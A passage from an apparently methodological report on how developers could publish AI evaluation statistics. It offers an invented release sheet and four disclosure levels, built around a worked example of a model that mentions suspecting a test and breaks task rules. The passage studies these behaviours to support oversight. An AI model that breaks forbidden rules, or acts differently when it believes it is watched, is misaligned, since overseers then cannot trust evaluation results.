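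The other proposal comes from *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report by the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology. It asks companies to publish summary statistics on how people use AI in high-risk areas such as health care and education, with experts in each area advising on which numbers to include. One of the report's examples is Google's decision to stop its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Without knowing how many people asked such questions, nobody outside Google could judge whether the ban blocked more misinformation than useful answers.

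Nicholas considers summary reports less risky for privacy than access to chat logs. They also don't rely on data donated by volunteers, who may not be typical users. But he warns that a company's methods can be opaque and that it can choose numbers that serve its own interests. Clear definitions and a list of statistics agreed in advance would reduce both problems.

### A release sheet for the running example

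The sheet below and the four levels after it combine the methods and proposals described so far. No organisation has adopted them as a standard, and all the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact model version, test dates, temperature, tools and length limit |
| Items and runs | 200 invented office tasks, each with one explicit rule; 5 runs per item |
| Difficulty | A rating from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard) that two staff members agreed on before the first run; 40 items at each level |
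| Mentions being tested | The reasoning or answer states or suspects that the task is a test. A judge model labels each run; the sheet includes its version, instructions and cutoff |
| Breaks a rule | The log shows an action that the item forbids. A program checks every log |
| Grading errors | Two people read all 20 runs with both features and 60 from each of the other three groups. They disagreed with the judge about mentions in 1 of 20 runs with both features, 2 of 60 with only a mention, 2 of 60 with only a broken rule, and 1 of 60 with neither. They found no errors by the program |
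| Exclusions | 12 runs crashed before the model acted, and the developer repeated them. It excluded no others |
| Variation between items | Variance of the item averages: 0.1428 for mentions and 0.0632 for broken rules. Covariance between them: −0.0150 (all divided by 200) |
| Added noise | None, because the items contain no user data and the recipients hold none of the rows |
| Choices and corrections | The developer fixed all definitions and planned tables before the first run, and dates every later correction |

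The last field matters even for careful developers, because outsiders who copied an earlier version need to know what has been corrected. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows that, two days after publication, Anthropic corrected a model's name on several figures and the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark.

The sheet's counts are:

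| Difficulty | Runs | Mentions a test | Breaks a rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 | 200 | 34 | 34 | 6 |
| 3 | 200 | 60 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 86 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 200 | 112 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 20 |

The totals again give a correlation of −0.107. The rows show that it is negative because the model mentions tests mostly on hard items and breaks rules mostly on easy ones. At four of the five levels, it broke rules slightly more often in the runs that mention a test. At the easiest level, for example, it broke rules in 3 of the 8 runs that mention a test and 57 of the 192 that don't. These differences are too small to be reliable, but there is no sign that suspicion improves behaviour.

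The variation between items leads to the same conclusion. Subtracting the covariance of the item averages from the total covariance of −0.016 leaves a within-item covariance of −0.001, with a standard error of about 0.002. So across repeated attempts at the same item, the model's behaviour has no clear link to whether it mentions a test.

The sheet gives the judge's errors separately for each group because an overall error rate could be misleading. If the judge missed 14 mentions of testing, all in runs that break a rule, it would have mislabeled only 1.4% of the runs, but the true correlation would be −0.02 instead of −0.107. With the error rates in the sheet, the corrected correlation is about −0.09. The number of runs that people read also matters, because finding no missed violations among 120 runs that the program had passed still allows an error rate of up to roughly 2.5%, or about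 22 of the 880 runs.

The breakdown by difficulty becomes more useful if the developer also publishes statistics on use, as Nicholas recommends. If 60% of users' tasks were at the easiest level and 10% at each of the others, the expected rule-breaking rate would be 21%, not 12%. This assumes that the model breaks rules as often on real tasks as on test tasks of the same difficulty.

### Four levels of release

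A developer could publish less than the full sheet. Each level below includes the numbers from the previous levels, and every level must also include the definitions, exclusions and grading errors.

| Level | Questions it answers | Questions it leaves open | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average only: the model breaks a rule in 12% of runs | Roughly how models compare, and which averages rise together across models | Whether a gap is chance, and whether two features go together within a model | The overall rate, which may embarrass the developer |
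| 2. Average with sample size and standard error: 1,000 runs, 200 items, 1.8 points | Whether the rate differs from a threshold or another model's rate by more than chance | Whether the model behaves differently when it mentions a test | The size of the test |
| 3. Covariances within each model: for two yes/no features, the count of 20 runs with both | Correlations, linear regressions, and adjustments for any recorded column | Whether the relationship is curved or differs between kinds of items | What the evaluator records, and how those features are related |
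| 4. Covariances within subgroups: the counts at each difficulty level | Whether the relationship holds in every group, and what rate to expect for a different mix of tasks | Which event came first in a run, and the effect of anything nobody recorded | Results for small groups, and the kinds of tasks on which the model is weakest |

The safety results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite don't reach level 1 because they give a change in score rather than an average. The sandbox result for Mythos 5.2 nearly reaches level 2 because readers can estimate the standard error from the number of scenarios. A paired comparison of two models also requires the correlation between their scores, which Miller proposed reporting.

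Moving from level 2 to level 3 gives the most help in studying correlations relative to the extra data published. If a developer already publishes the rates of two yes/no features and the number of runs, it needs to add only one count. Adjusting for difficulty takes four more numbers: the difficulty rating's average, its variance, and its covariance with each feature. A reasonable minimum is therefore level 3 plus the sheet's three numbers on variation between items (two variances and a covariance).

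Publishing level 4 requires more caution. Only 8 runs at the easiest difficulty mention a test, so the breakdown provides little evidence about suspicion there. Privacy noise at ε = 1 would be large compared with the smallest inner counts. A breakdown of dangerous capabilities by type of weapon could also help an attacker choose a model. For invented office tasks, the small counts and weak spots are not very sensitive, so the developer can publish all five rows. For tests built from users' conversations or dangerous questions, it could publish level 3 openly and give level 4 only to approved researchers.
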